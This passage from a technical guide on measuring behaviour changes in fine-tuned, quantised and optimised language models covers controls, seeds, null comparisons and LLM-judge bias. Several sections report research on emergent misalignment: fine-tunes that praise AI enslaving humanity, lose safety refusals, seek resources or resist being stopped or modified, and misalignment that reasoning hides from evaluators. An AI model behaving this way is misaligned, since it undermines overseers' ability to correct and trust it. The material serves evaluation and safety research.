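| Avoiding deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% | 24.5 points | 23.1 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% | 12.0 | 19.5 |
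| Safe conduct in text games | 84.6% | 80.8% | 66.9% | 17.7 | 13.9 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Fine-tuning on secure code raised the truthfulness score by 7.5 points, so comparing the model trained on insecure code with the original model understates the harm done by the insecure examples. In the text games, fine-tuning on secure code lowered the score by 3.8 points, so the same comparison overstates the harm.

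### Training seeds

The training seed sets the random starting values of any new weights and the order in which the model sees its examples. Researchers have studied its effect by training many copies of one model with different seeds. In 2021, one group trained ten copies of GPT-2. In 2022, the MultiBERTs project released 25 copies of BERT, another early language model. In 2024, a third group trained ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

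van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy hardly depended on the seed, but individual answers did. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), and found values of about 0.5. On questions with four options, two models that guess evenly agree 25% of the time, so a kappa of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Two equally accurate copies would therefore disagree on more than a third. These models are tiny and often guess, so larger models probably agree more.

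Two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy, and only those two had sudden jumps in training error. An evaluator should check the training curves of retrained copies for such jumps, because one faulty run can make the benign range far too wide.

Fine-tuned copies start from the same trained weights, so they should differ less than models trained from scratch, but the seed can still matter a great deal. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports fine-tuning with five seeds on standard language tasks. On one task, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points across seeds (a variance of 18.2). No seed was consistently better than the others.

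Under the rule already used for reruns, two conditions with one training run each must differ by about 12 points to stand out when the standard deviation is 4.3 points. With five training runs each, the threshold is about 5 points. Asking more questions doesn't help, because every answer still comes from the same few training runs.

Few researchers do this, because fine-tuning large models is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of human-like biases in models, used three seeds and notes that comparisons across seeds are rare.

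### Neighbouring checkpoints

Checkpoints from the end of a single training run can substitute for retrained models and take less compute. *Signal and Noise* established how closely the spread in their scores follows the spread between seeds. It also found that, over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models, scores on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 points.

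The spread depends on the task. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested a 13-billion-parameter model throughout its training. Over the last fifth of the checkpoints, the standard deviation was 0.5 points for mathematical reasoning, 2.9 for multiple-choice questions and 0.6 for the average of all categories. An evaluator who used the 0.6 figure to judge multiple-choice scores would mistake many harmless differences for real changes. By the usual rule of 2.8 standard deviations, two checkpoints must differ by about 8 points on multiple choice before the difference counts as a change, though some of the measured spread may be real improvement during training.

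Many answers still switched between right and wrong late in training. Scores were no steadier in the larger models than in the smaller ones, which had as few as 150 million parameters.

In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) point out that scores can be unstable both because of luck in the answers and because a checkpoint may be temporarily better or worse than the training run as a whole. To reduce the second effect, they average the weights of the last *N* checkpoints. If the checkpoints' random errors are independent, this divides the variance of the error by *N*.

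The same team trained 12 small models with different methods, ranked them, and then gave them all identical fine-tuning. When the first ranking used one greedy answer per problem, half of the 66 pairs of models changed order after fine-tuning, so the ranking predicted the later order no better than chance. When the team instead gave each model 16 tries per problem and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right, only 15 pairs changed order.

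This scoring suits tests of ability but would be dangerous for tests of safety. A model that refuses a harmful request only half the time would almost certainly refuse at least once in 16 tries, and pass. An averaged checkpoint can be a steadier reference than any single checkpoint, but users will receive a real checkpoint, so the release decision should depend on how that one behaves.

### What harmless fine-tuning does to a model

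Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then gave them 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories of use that the developers' policies prohibit. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo follow nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly, also weakened the models' safety, though less. The researchers suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful conflicts with keeping it harmless.

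*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises more specific explanations that later researchers have proposed. Safety training seems to act mainly on the first few tokens of a reply and on a small part of the weights, so other training easily disturbs it. Models also tend to revert towards what they learned in their original training, which used far more text. The content of the new examples also matters, and a filter for harmful text can't catch examples that don't contain any.

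The effect of harmless fine-tuning varies too much for an evaluator to assume a standard figure. GPT-4o refused as many harmful requests after fine-tuning on secure code as before, unlike the models that Kaplan fine-tuned on correct medical advice.

Harmless fine-tuning can also affect behaviour other than refusals. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) compared the original, secure-code and insecure-code versions of four models. Each version answered 30 questions about morality ten times as each of 100 characters, and the researchers measured how consistently a character gave the same answer. Consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. Without the secure-code versions, they might have attributed the whole loss to the insecure examples.

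The same harmless fine-tune can have different effects on different questionnaires. In the morality test, the original GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time, the secure-code version 48% and the insecure-code version 73%. In a personality test, the figures were 30%, 27% and 60%. Fine-tuning on secure code accounted for more than half of the rise in the first test and none of it in the second. An evaluator therefore has to run the control on the same questions as the model being tested.

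The effect also differs between models. Training on secure code barely changed GPT-4.1's alignment score (93.3 out of 100 before and 93.6 after) but lowered Qwen3's from 93.1 to 82.1. Costa and Vicente trained Qwen3 only once on each kind of code, so part of that drop could be due to chance.

### Controls in studies of emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned only on insecure code could give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The team compared the model with one trained on secure code, which did not misbehave this way, so fine-tuning on code in general could not be the cause. They also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave an educational reason for it. Kaplan recounts that this caused little misalignment,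 so the insecure code alone can't explain the result either. The model evidently also learns from the context in which it supplies the code.

Schreiber and Goldstein defined a model as showing emergent misalignment if its version trained on insecure code scores significantly worse than its version trained on secure code. They tested 12 open models, nearly all with two training seeds, on 240 unfinished sentences. A judge scored each completion from 0 to 10. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed the effect with both seeds, and three others with one.

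A result that is significant with one seed but not another doesn't prove that the seeds disagree. The insecure-code version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.99 points below the secure-code version with one seed (p = 0.051) and 2.06 points below with the other (p < 0.001). If the two estimates are equally precise, the gap between them is only about 1.5 times its standard error. For Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, insecure code lowered the score by 0.33 points with one seed and raised it by 0.37 with the other (p = 0.038). Taken alone, the second result would be statistically significant evidence that insecure code improved the model.

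The p-values account for variation between completions, but not between training runs. They can show that one insecure-code fine-tune differs from one secure-code fine-tune, but not that another pair would differ in the same way. Across the 11 models with results for both seeds, the gap between secure and insecure code changed by an average of 0.6 points from one seed to the other, so a half-point gap from a single seed is very weak evidence that the two kinds of training have different effects.

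This makes it hard to compare results across models. Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models (a correlation of 0.67), though a few very large models account for most of the relationship. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which covers 104 combinations of model and dataset, reports no clear relationship with size. It used only one training run per combination, so random variation could hide a moderate relationship. The two studies also used different models and data.

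The choice of reference can create a pattern as well as change its size. Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment after training on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). When Schreiber and Goldstein measured the loss against the secure-code versions instead, the correlation weakened to −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. Well-aligned models may therefore lose more alignment from any fine-tuning, rather than from insecure code in particular.

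Schreiber and Goldstein also compared secure-code and insecure-code checkpoints after the same number of training steps. At the last checkpoint without a significant difference in alignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task. This makes stopping early look promising, but they called a checkpoint safe whenever p was 0.05 or more. With a smaller test, they would have called more checkpoints safe because they would have missed more differences.

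Controls can also show whether a test prompt causes misbehaviour by itself. One proposed remedy for emergent misalignment is to add an instruction to be evil during training, so that the model associates the insecure code with that instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained this way did much better on standard tests but still misbehaved when given other instructions, including innocent ones. The same innocent instructions did not cause substantial misalignment in the original model or in a model fine-tuned on secure code, so the instructions alone did not explain the misbehaviour.

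A harmless control has to match the suspect data in form as well as quantity. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and a second round of risky advice no longer harmed it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. Comparing models fine-tuned on the two original datasets would therefore have mixed the effect of length with the effect of bad advice.

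### A worked case: medical advice in measured doses

Kaplan's study of drift, published in October 2026, combines most of these controls. It used Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned versions on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions and varied only the share of harmful answers. The answers were all correct for some versions, all harmful for others, and between 1% and 99% harmful for others still.

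The 0% fine-tune, trained only on correct answers, was the reference. The main test measured self-interest. Its 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether a model would turn down resources or influence that its task didn't require. A second test of the same size measured whether the model would accept being stopped or modified, and a third contained 35 harmful requests. Another language model classified the replies.

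Each version answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers differed by an average of 0.6 points over 40 versions. Kaplan also retrained some versions with a second seed. With reasoning on, self-interest in the two fully harmful Qwen versions was 12.1 and 12.4 points worse than in the 0% fine-tune. For Llama, the figures were 30.6 and 25.3. The two Llama figures differ by about 5 points, which is within the noise of the test and small compared with the effect.

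The next table gives the change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the 0% fine-tune.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

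The 75% version was indistinguishable from a model trained on correct advice with reasoning on, but gave acceptable answers 30 points less often with reasoning off. Even a little reasoning hid most of the change in a separate run, where the 75% version was 21 points worse than the 0% version when neither could reason, but only 5 points worse when both could reason for up to 256 tokens.

One possible reason is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training take effect. A ceiling on the scores explains a little of the result, because the 0% version already gave acceptable answers about 97% of the time with reasoning on.

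The reasoning setting therefore affects the scores of both the control and the fine-tune under test. Reasoning raised the 0% version's score from 84% to 97%, so an evaluator who tested the fine-tune with reasoning on and the control with it off would find the fine-tune better than the control. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so Kaplan recommends testing with and without it.

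The smallest change that the self-interest test would detect 80% of the time was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, because their answers varied more. For harmful requests it was between 11 and 23 points, so the difference in refusal rates with reasoning on between the unmodified Qwen (87%) and its 0% fine-tune (79%) could be noise or a real loss.

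The drift would not have shown in an overall score. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour and compared the fully harmful version with the others. Self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, but the share of acceptable answers over all seven fell by only 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. If all seven counted equally, those two changes would lower the average by about 5 points, too little for a run of that size to detect.

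Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight for the main study because they had changed most. The largest results tend to be inflated by chance, so Kaplan wrote new questions for both, and the drop in self-interest shrank from 18 points to 12. The original evidence for emergent misalignment had a similar weakness. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Betley and colleagues selected their eight main questions after seeing interesting answers. The misalignment rate was 20% on those eight and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

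The matched control was even more important for measurements inside the model. Kaplan used published software to measure how far Qwen's internal activity had moved in a direction associated with seeking power. Training on correct medical advice shifted this measurement about twice as much as training on harmful answers then added, although it did not make the model's answers more self-interested. A harmless fine-tune would have looked alarming if compared only with the unmodified model. On some traits, two training seeds gave measurements that differed by up to about 20% of the full effect, while changing the test prompts changed them by only 1% to 3%, so error bars based on the prompts alone would be far too narrow.

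Fine-tuning also made Qwen much more likely to use up its token allowance before answering. The unmodified model almost never did so, but the 0% version ran out at least once on 30% of the questions and the fully harmful version on 40%. A count of unfinished answers can therefore help detect fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence of whether the training was harmful.

A single harmless fine-tune doesn't show how much harmless fine-tunes vary, so a second one on another subject is a useful check. For Llama, Kaplan also trained a version on prudent financial advice, and its self-interest score was only 1.4 points below that of the version trained on correct medical advice. The interval ran from −6.4 to +3.4, so the two could still differ by several points. Training on risky financial advice gave a score 41 points lower than training on prudent advice. The prudent answers matched the risky ones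 in length and tone, but a different model wrote them, so some of the 41-point difference could still come from style.

The variation of up to 3 points between server instances affects the results with reasoning on, because Kaplan ran many of those versions on different instances from the 0% fine-tune. It can't explain the 30-point drop with reasoning off, because all of those versions ran on the same server. With reasoning on, drift appears somewhere between 75% and 90% harmful, but this range is less certain because it depends on single training runs at 90%, 95% and 99%.

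Both models are small, and the study covers only two training topics and three kinds of chat behaviour. Larger models may well react differently. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, only models above 200 billion parameters became misaligned with both seeds after training on insecure code. Training on reckless medical advice, however, misaligned all 12 models in their medical test, including small ones. It is still unknown whether reasoning would hide the change as thoroughly in a much larger model.

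## Checking the measuring procedure with null comparisons and known changes

When a test finds no difference between two models, they may behave alike, or the test may be unable to detect the difference. An evaluator can check the test by running it on cases where the answer is known. A null comparison, in which the true difference is zero, shows whether the test reports changes that don't exist. A positive control, in which one version has been deliberately changed in a known way, shows whether the test detects that change.

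Neither null comparisons nor known changes are enough alone. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that one judge, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score. Because it scores nearly everything alike, such a judge would pass almost any null comparison but would also miss most real changes.

### Two samples from one model

Kaplan's study of inference optimisations, published in September 2026, uses both checks when measuring how much a model's answers deteriorate after engineers make it cheaper to run. Qwen2.5-7B answered 220 prompts at temperature 0.7. The prompts were 40 requests for explanations in English, 40 for explanations in Chinese, 60 for short Python functions, 40 arithmetic problems, and 40 harder problems in mathematics and programming. A Claude model rated each answer separately from 1 (unusable) to 7 (excellent) and was not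 told which version of Qwen had written it.

The unmodified model answered every prompt twice. An optimised version's score on a prompt is its answer's rating minus the average rating of those two reference answers. In a pilot with one reference answer per prompt, a weak reference answer raised every optimised version's score, and this accounted for about half the variance in the scores. With two reference answers, that share fell to 12%.

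The two reference answers also provide the null comparison. Their expected difference is zero for the following reasons:

1. The same model, prompt and settings produce both answers, so both come from one probability distribution.
2. The model draws them independently, so swapping the labels "first" and "second" changes nothing about which results are likely.
3. The judge sees only the prompt and one answer, so its rating can depend on the text but not on the label.
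4. The two ratings therefore have the same expected value, including anything the judge unfairly adds or takes away. Their expected difference is zero on every prompt, and so is the average.

Kaplan's measured difference of −0.05 points is consistent with the expected difference of zero. A clearly non-zero result would have meant that one of the premises was false, for instance because the provider had updated the judge between the two batches.

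The comparison also measures the noise. The difference between the two reference ratings had a standard deviation of 0.94 points across prompts. If *v* is the variance of one rating, the difference between two has variance 2*v*, while the score of an equally good version has variance *v* + *v*/2 = 1.5*v*. The score's standard deviation should therefore be 0.94 × √(1.5/2) = 0.81, and Kaplan measured 0.84. Over 220 prompts, that gives a margin of error of 1.96 × 0.84/√220 = 0.11 points.

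A single null comparison is a weak test of whether the error bars are right. If they were half the correct width, the interval would still include zero about two-thirds of the time. In the later study of drift, Kaplan repeated the comparison for 40 versions on each of three tests. The 95% intervals excluded zero for 2, 1 and 0 of the 40 versions, and about 2 would be expected by chance alone. Intervals of half the correct width would have excluded zero for about 13.

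### A null comparison that runs the new code

Comparing two samples from the ordinary model can't reveal a fault in the software that runs an optimised version, so Kaplan's second null comparison uses speculative decoding under its strict acceptance rule. This rule should leave the output probabilities unchanged, but a mistake in the code that proposes, checks and discards tokens can still make the answers worse. In the final run on Qwen, this comparison gave +0.05 points, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.16.

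Other kinds of change need their own harmless setting. Kaplan suggests that a tool for shortening prompts could return the text unchanged, and that a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the output) could run at zero strength. By the same logic, a team that fine-tunes models could run its whole training and serving process with the training step size set to zero.

### When a null comparison is not zero

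Kaplan's null comparison for speculative decoding on Llama 3.1 8B gave a non-zero reading of −0.14 points. The evaluator should first ask how easily chance could produce such a result. Its p-value is about 0.03, but Kaplan ran four null comparisons, two on each model. If they were independent, at least one of their 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance 19% of the time, so this reading alone is weak evidence of a fault.

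The next step is to look for a pattern that a fault would leave. Kaplan found most of the deficit in the 40 hard problems, where the reading was −0.46 (interval −0.81 to −0.11). On those problems:

- a looser form of speculative decoding, which runs the same code, read −0.44;
- the 4-bit draft model read −0.01 when it answered alone, so neither a poor draft model nor an unusually good pair of reference answers explains the deficit;
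- leaving out the prompts with answers that never finished made almost no difference (−0.45);
- answers from speculative decoding averaged 1,185 tokens, against 874 for the ordinary model.

This suggests that the cause is the code or its rounding. To test the rounding, Kaplan used the full model as its own draft model and got −0.16, but the interval ran from −0.56 to +0.24, so the result is inconclusive. Running more hard problems with new random seeds would show whether the deficit is real.

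Until then, the evaluator shouldn't subtract 0.14 from the other results. Quantised copies that answer on their own don't use the speculative code, so its error doesn't affect them. For versions that do use it, a difference of about this size can't count as a real loss. Kaplan reported the reading as unexplained but smaller than 0.3 points, the equivalence margin fixed in advance. If it had been larger than the margin, no comparison that used that code would have been trustworthy.

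### Changes of known size

Kaplan's positive controls were two versions of Qwen that used only the first 15 of the model's 28 layers for each new token. In earlier tests they had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points, which Kaplan recorded as predictions. This time they lost 1.07 and 1.67 points. The procedure detected both losses and put them in the right order, but the predictions were too small by factors of 1.8 and 1.6.

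Kaplan says the gap arose because the earlier tests used greedy decoding and did not include the hard problems. Recalculating from the published results without the hard problems gives losses of about 0.74 and 1.30 points, so those problems account for most of the gap. The size of a positive control's effect is therefore known only for the prompts and settings on which someone measured it.

Both controls also lost more than three times the 0.3-point margin, so they don't prove that the procedure would detect a loss close to that margin. A milder control would be a better test, and Kaplan's study of drift created some by varying the share of harmful training data.

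After these checks, Kaplan measured the quantised copies. The 4-bit copies scored +0.01 points on Qwen (interval −0.10 to +0.12) and −0.10 on Llama (−0.24 to +0.04). Both were equivalent to the original within the margin. The 3-bit copies were clearly worse, by amounts that depended on the model and the type of prompt.

| Prompts | Qwen, 3-bit copy | Llama, 3-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | −0.09 | −0.09 |
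| Explanations in English | −0.46 | −1.49 |
| Python functions | −0.84 | −3.11 |
| Explanations in Chinese | −0.91 | −2.02 |
| Hard problems | −1.11 | −1.86 |
| All 220 prompts | −0.70 | −1.84 |

An evaluator can test a judge in the same two ways before using it. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave two judges 102 pairs of identical answers, and neither judge ever preferred one copy to the other. They then used pairs in which a benchmark marked one answer as better. With neutral instructions, the first judge chose the better answer 82% of the time and the second 87%. With stricter instructions, these rates fell to 59% and 79%. The first judge became too cautious, declaring 67 ties in 204 comparisons instead of 1. The null test could not reveal this loss of sensitivity because the judge scored perfectly on it under both sets of instructions.

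A judge can also do well overall but badly on one type of task. In a larger test, another judge passed both checks overall, but under the strict instructions it chose the better answer only 38% of the time on tasks about following precise instructions. The evaluator therefore needs a positive control for each behaviour being studied.

### Judge noise and model noise

Rescoring the same answers shows how much of the noise comes from the judge. When Kaplan's judge rated a fifth of the answers a second time, it gave the same rating in 86% of cases and was never more than one point off. The two ratings of one answer differed with a standard deviation of 0.37 points, against 0.94 for ratings of two fresh answers. Squaring both figures gives the judge about 15% of the variance. (Kaplan's figure is 8%, apparently because it compares the noise in one rating with the noise in a difference between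 ratings.)

If the judge's random error accounts for 15% of the variance, eliminating it would narrow the intervals by only about 8%. Adding 40 prompts to the 220 would narrow them by the same amount, and adding prompts is usually the better choice. Kaplan reached the same conclusion in a study of drift, using a different judge that labelled 600 replies twice and gave 98.5% of them the same label both times.

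Other judges are less consistent. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda et al., 2026) found that in one project on converting databases, a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items even at temperature 0. Every evaluator can check for this by rescoring a sample, which requires no new answers from the model. If the judge is noisy, averaging several of its ratings helps. Adding different judges may help less than expected, because *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that they tend to make the same mistakes.

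Rescoring detects only random error, though. A judge that favours long answers will favour them again the second time.

### Whether a judge's bias cancels

Kaplan argues in the study of drift that a judge need not be more capable than the model it rates, because the judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after the change. The exception is a change that the judge cannot detect at all. Kaplan adds that the null test "shows this directly", but the test shows that biases cancel only for two samples of one model, whose answers have the same distribution. A real change alters the answers and may also alter the judge's errors.

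Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, sets out the arithmetic for a judge that labels answers good or bad. Let *p* be the true share of bad answers, *α* the share of good answers that the judge wrongly calls bad, and *β* the share of bad answers that it misses. The measured share is then too high by

*b* = *α*(1 − *p*) − *βp*,

and the measured difference between two versions is wrong by the difference between their values of *b*.

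This can be nonzero even when the error rates are equal, because *b* also depends on *p*. Suppose the judge misses 10% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, while the true share of bad answers rises from 10% to 30%. The judge reports a rise from 13.5% to 30.5%, which is 17 points instead of 20. Equal error rates multiply the true difference by 1 − *α* − *β*, which is 0.85 here. A difference of zero stays zero, and a real change keeps its direction but looks smaller than it is.

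In Kaplan's data, the classifier for medical advice recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful and wrongly flagged none of the correct ones. With reasoning off, it found harmful advice in 54% of answers from the fully harmful Qwen fine-tune and in none from the fine-tune on correct advice. If it also missed 23% of the harmful answers in this comparison, the true difference was about 70 percentage points rather than 54.

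Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they can make the measured share change when the true share hasn't. If the true share stays at 10% but a new writing style makes the judge wrongly flag 15% of good answers instead of 5%, the measured share rises from 13.5% to 22.5%.

Crayton found a probable case of this in a study of how models respond to pressure. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, then received a follow-up message. An automatic scorer agreed with a reference rater on 92% of 288 responses. It wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of the acceptable responses, depending on the message, but the samples were too small to show that these rates really differed. On 300 matched cases, one kind of pressure raised the rate of invented claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer's labels, and by 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero,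 according to the reference rater's. The finding clearly depends on which labels are used, but neither figure can be treated as the true one, because the reference rater was itself a language model.

A judge can also be better at assessing one model than another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures this ability as 1 − *α* − *β*, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 when marking a Gemma model and 0.38 when marking a Qwen model. On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but the judge's raw labels put them 4.6 points apart in the opposite direction. The problem is probably smaller for two versions of one model, which should be more alike than Gemma and Qwen, and smaller for an 8-bit copy than for a fine-tune that changes the length or tone of the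 answers.

An LLM judge may favour longer answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found a strong preference for longer answers in cheap models and none in frontier ones, so evaluators need to test their own judge. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated a judge with this preference. In the simulation, a new prompt improved a model's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter, and the judge's score fell by 0.08. The judge's agreement with human ratings was still 0.83, which most researchers would consider good.

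Arawjo also shows the reverse with real essays. A panel of six judges found a significant difference in quality between essays on four topics (p = 0.0002), while trained human raters found none (p = 0.47). The panel rated essays on one topic 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale, and averaging the six judges' scores did not remove this bias.

A judge's bias sometimes cancels in the difference between two rates but not in their ratio. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports how often a model gave biased answers as compression increased from 4 bits to 1. The rate rose from 4.2% to 7.8% by one judge's count and from 23.8% to 26.6% by another's. The increases are similar, at 3.6 and 2.8 percentage points, but the first rate nearly doubled while the second grew by about an eighth.

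### Correcting and replacing a judge

Human labels can correct a judge's bias if people rate a random sample of answers from both versions without knowing which version produced each answer. The evaluator subtracts the judge's difference between versions on the sample from the human difference, then adds the result to the judge's difference over all the answers. If the judge's scores show no difference overall, but on the sample the human ratings differ by 2 points and the judge's by 0.5, the corrected difference is 1.5 points. Arawjo's method also gives the judge's scores less weight when they track the human ratings poorly, and it widens the interval to allow for the small sample.

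With 15 human ratings per version, the correction recovered a gain of 1.43 points in the simulated example, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. However, it detected the gain in only about 63% of repeated simulations. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per version, and even that may be too few. Crayton tried a different correction, using 48 labelled responses per message, and got an interval from −15 to +20 points. Directly rating the same cases under both messages was much more informative.

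A judge's bias is unlikely to cancel out if the judge changes between releases. Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three judges score the same proposals. The newer Qwen judge gave scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the older one, which would look like an improvement in any model it rated. Replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2 changed 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30%.

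When a judge is replaced, one recommended check is to have the new judge score a fixed set of examples first, which takes about 200 calls. Recalibration can correct a uniform shift in scores. If the new judge ranks the examples differently, the old answers must be rescored, which is possible only if the evaluator has kept the reference model's answers. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score should not be used.

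## Testing whether a change exceeds harmless variation

A paired test can show that one version of a model is really less accurate than another. But harmless changes can also cause small, real losses, so the evaluator may need to compare the changed model with several harmlessly changed versions as well.

### Counting losses and gains

Kübler and colleagues adapted McNemar's 1947 test. The test sorts the items into four groups by whether each version of the model got them right. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B before and after they switched its key-value cache, the working memory for the attention calculation, to 8 bits.

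| | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit cache right | 9,487 | 1,042 (gains) |
| 8-bit cache wrong | 1,241 (losses) | 13,512 |

The 9,487 items that both versions got right add the same amount to both scores, and the 13,512 that both got wrong add nothing to either. Only the flips affect the difference, which is (1,241 − 1,042)/25,282, or 0.79 percentage points.

If the two versions are equally accurate on items of this kind, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The p-value is therefore the probability of getting at least as many heads as there were losses when a fair coin is tossed once for each flip. With eight losses in ten flips, it is (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or 5.5%. With nine losses, it is 1.1%. With 1,241 losses in 2,283 flips, it is about 0.00002, so the 8-bit cache almost certainly made the model less accurate.

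This version of the test is exact because it uses the coin-toss (binomial) probabilities directly, whereas McNemar used an approximation. It is also one-sided, since only a surplus of losses counts as evidence. An evaluator interested in changes in either direction should double the p-value. The test works for any behaviour with two outcomes, such as refusing or complying.

The same counts give the standard error of the difference. Each item contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference, and if losses and gains are equally likely, the variance of that contribution is the flip rate. The standard error is therefore √(flip rate/*N*), which is √(0.0903/25,282) = 0.19 points here, so the loss is 4.2 standard errors. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.44 points, and the same loss would be only 1.8 standard errors.

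The 8-bit (FP8) copy from the opening section, which lost no measurable accuracy, had nearly as many flips (8.7% of items against 9.0%). But 1,095 of them were losses and 1,106 were gains, which gives a p-value of 0.60.

The formula also implies that a loss of a given size is harder to detect when the change flips more items. On the 70B model, an 8-bit cache flipped 4.2% of 20,282 items and lowered the score by 0.29 points, which is 2.0 standard errors. With the 8B model's flip rate of 9.0%, the same loss on the same number of items would have been 1.4 standard errors.

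Questions whose answers never flip take computing time and provide no evidence. Kübler and colleagues ran the 8B model ten times at a low temperature on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and removed the questions that it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved the test but kept 89% of the flips caused by the 8-bit cache and 86% of those caused by a 4-bit copy. Percentage-point differences are larger on the shortened test than on the full one, so they no longer measure the change in ordinary accuracy. The method is riskier for fine-tuned models, which may change their answers to the removed questions.

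### What counts as an item

With many flips, the choice between the exact test and an approximation hardly matters. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five versions of the test on simulated data and found that their false-alarm rates were all within 1.1 points of the intended 5%. The tests can still disagree in borderline cases. For two models that differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 items, the approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054, a difference too small to base a decision on.

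Whether the items are independent matters far more. Kotawala examined two models that differed by 6.6 points on MMLU-Pro. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting such a gap. But a few of the benchmark's 14 subjects accounted for much of the gap, so questions on the same subject tended to favour the same model. The number of questions needed is then larger by a factor of

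1 + (*m* − 1) × *ICC*,

where *m* is the average number of questions per subject and *ICC* is the correlation between the differences on two questions from the same subject. Here *m* was about 859 and the correlation only 0.036, but the factor was over 30. The evaluator would need 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains. For the median pair of models, the factor was only 1.9. A fine-tune on a narrow subject is likely to change some subjects much more than others, so an evaluator should check whether one subject accounts for most of the flips.

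Counting repeated answers to one question as separate items can make the p-value far too small. For example, a test with 60 losses and 40 gains has a p-value of 0.028. If an evaluator runs both models five times at temperature 0, gets the same answers each time and counts every run separately, the totals become 300 losses and 200 gains. The p-value then falls to about 0.000005, even though the repeated runs added no information.

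Kübler and colleagues instead average the repeated scores on each item and use a permutation test, like the one Hua and colleagues used for bias scores. For each item, the program randomly decides whether to swap the two versions' averages. It repeats this process *m* times and counts how often the shuffled data show a loss at least as large as the real one. If that happens *b* times, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1). The added 1 prevents a p-value of zero, which a finite number of shuffles cannot justify.

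The permutation test also works on graded scores. On a truthfulness test scored between 0 and 1, the p-value for a 4-bit copy was 0.00001. When the scores were reduced to right or wrong, the p-value rose to 0.042, because this removed information about how much each score had changed.

### Combining several benchmarks

The 25,282 items come from six benchmarks, and Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine them:

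- The pooled test adds up all the losses and all the gains. It is the most sensitive when every benchmark gets slightly worse, but large benchmarks dominate it. MMLU-Pro alone has nearly half the items.
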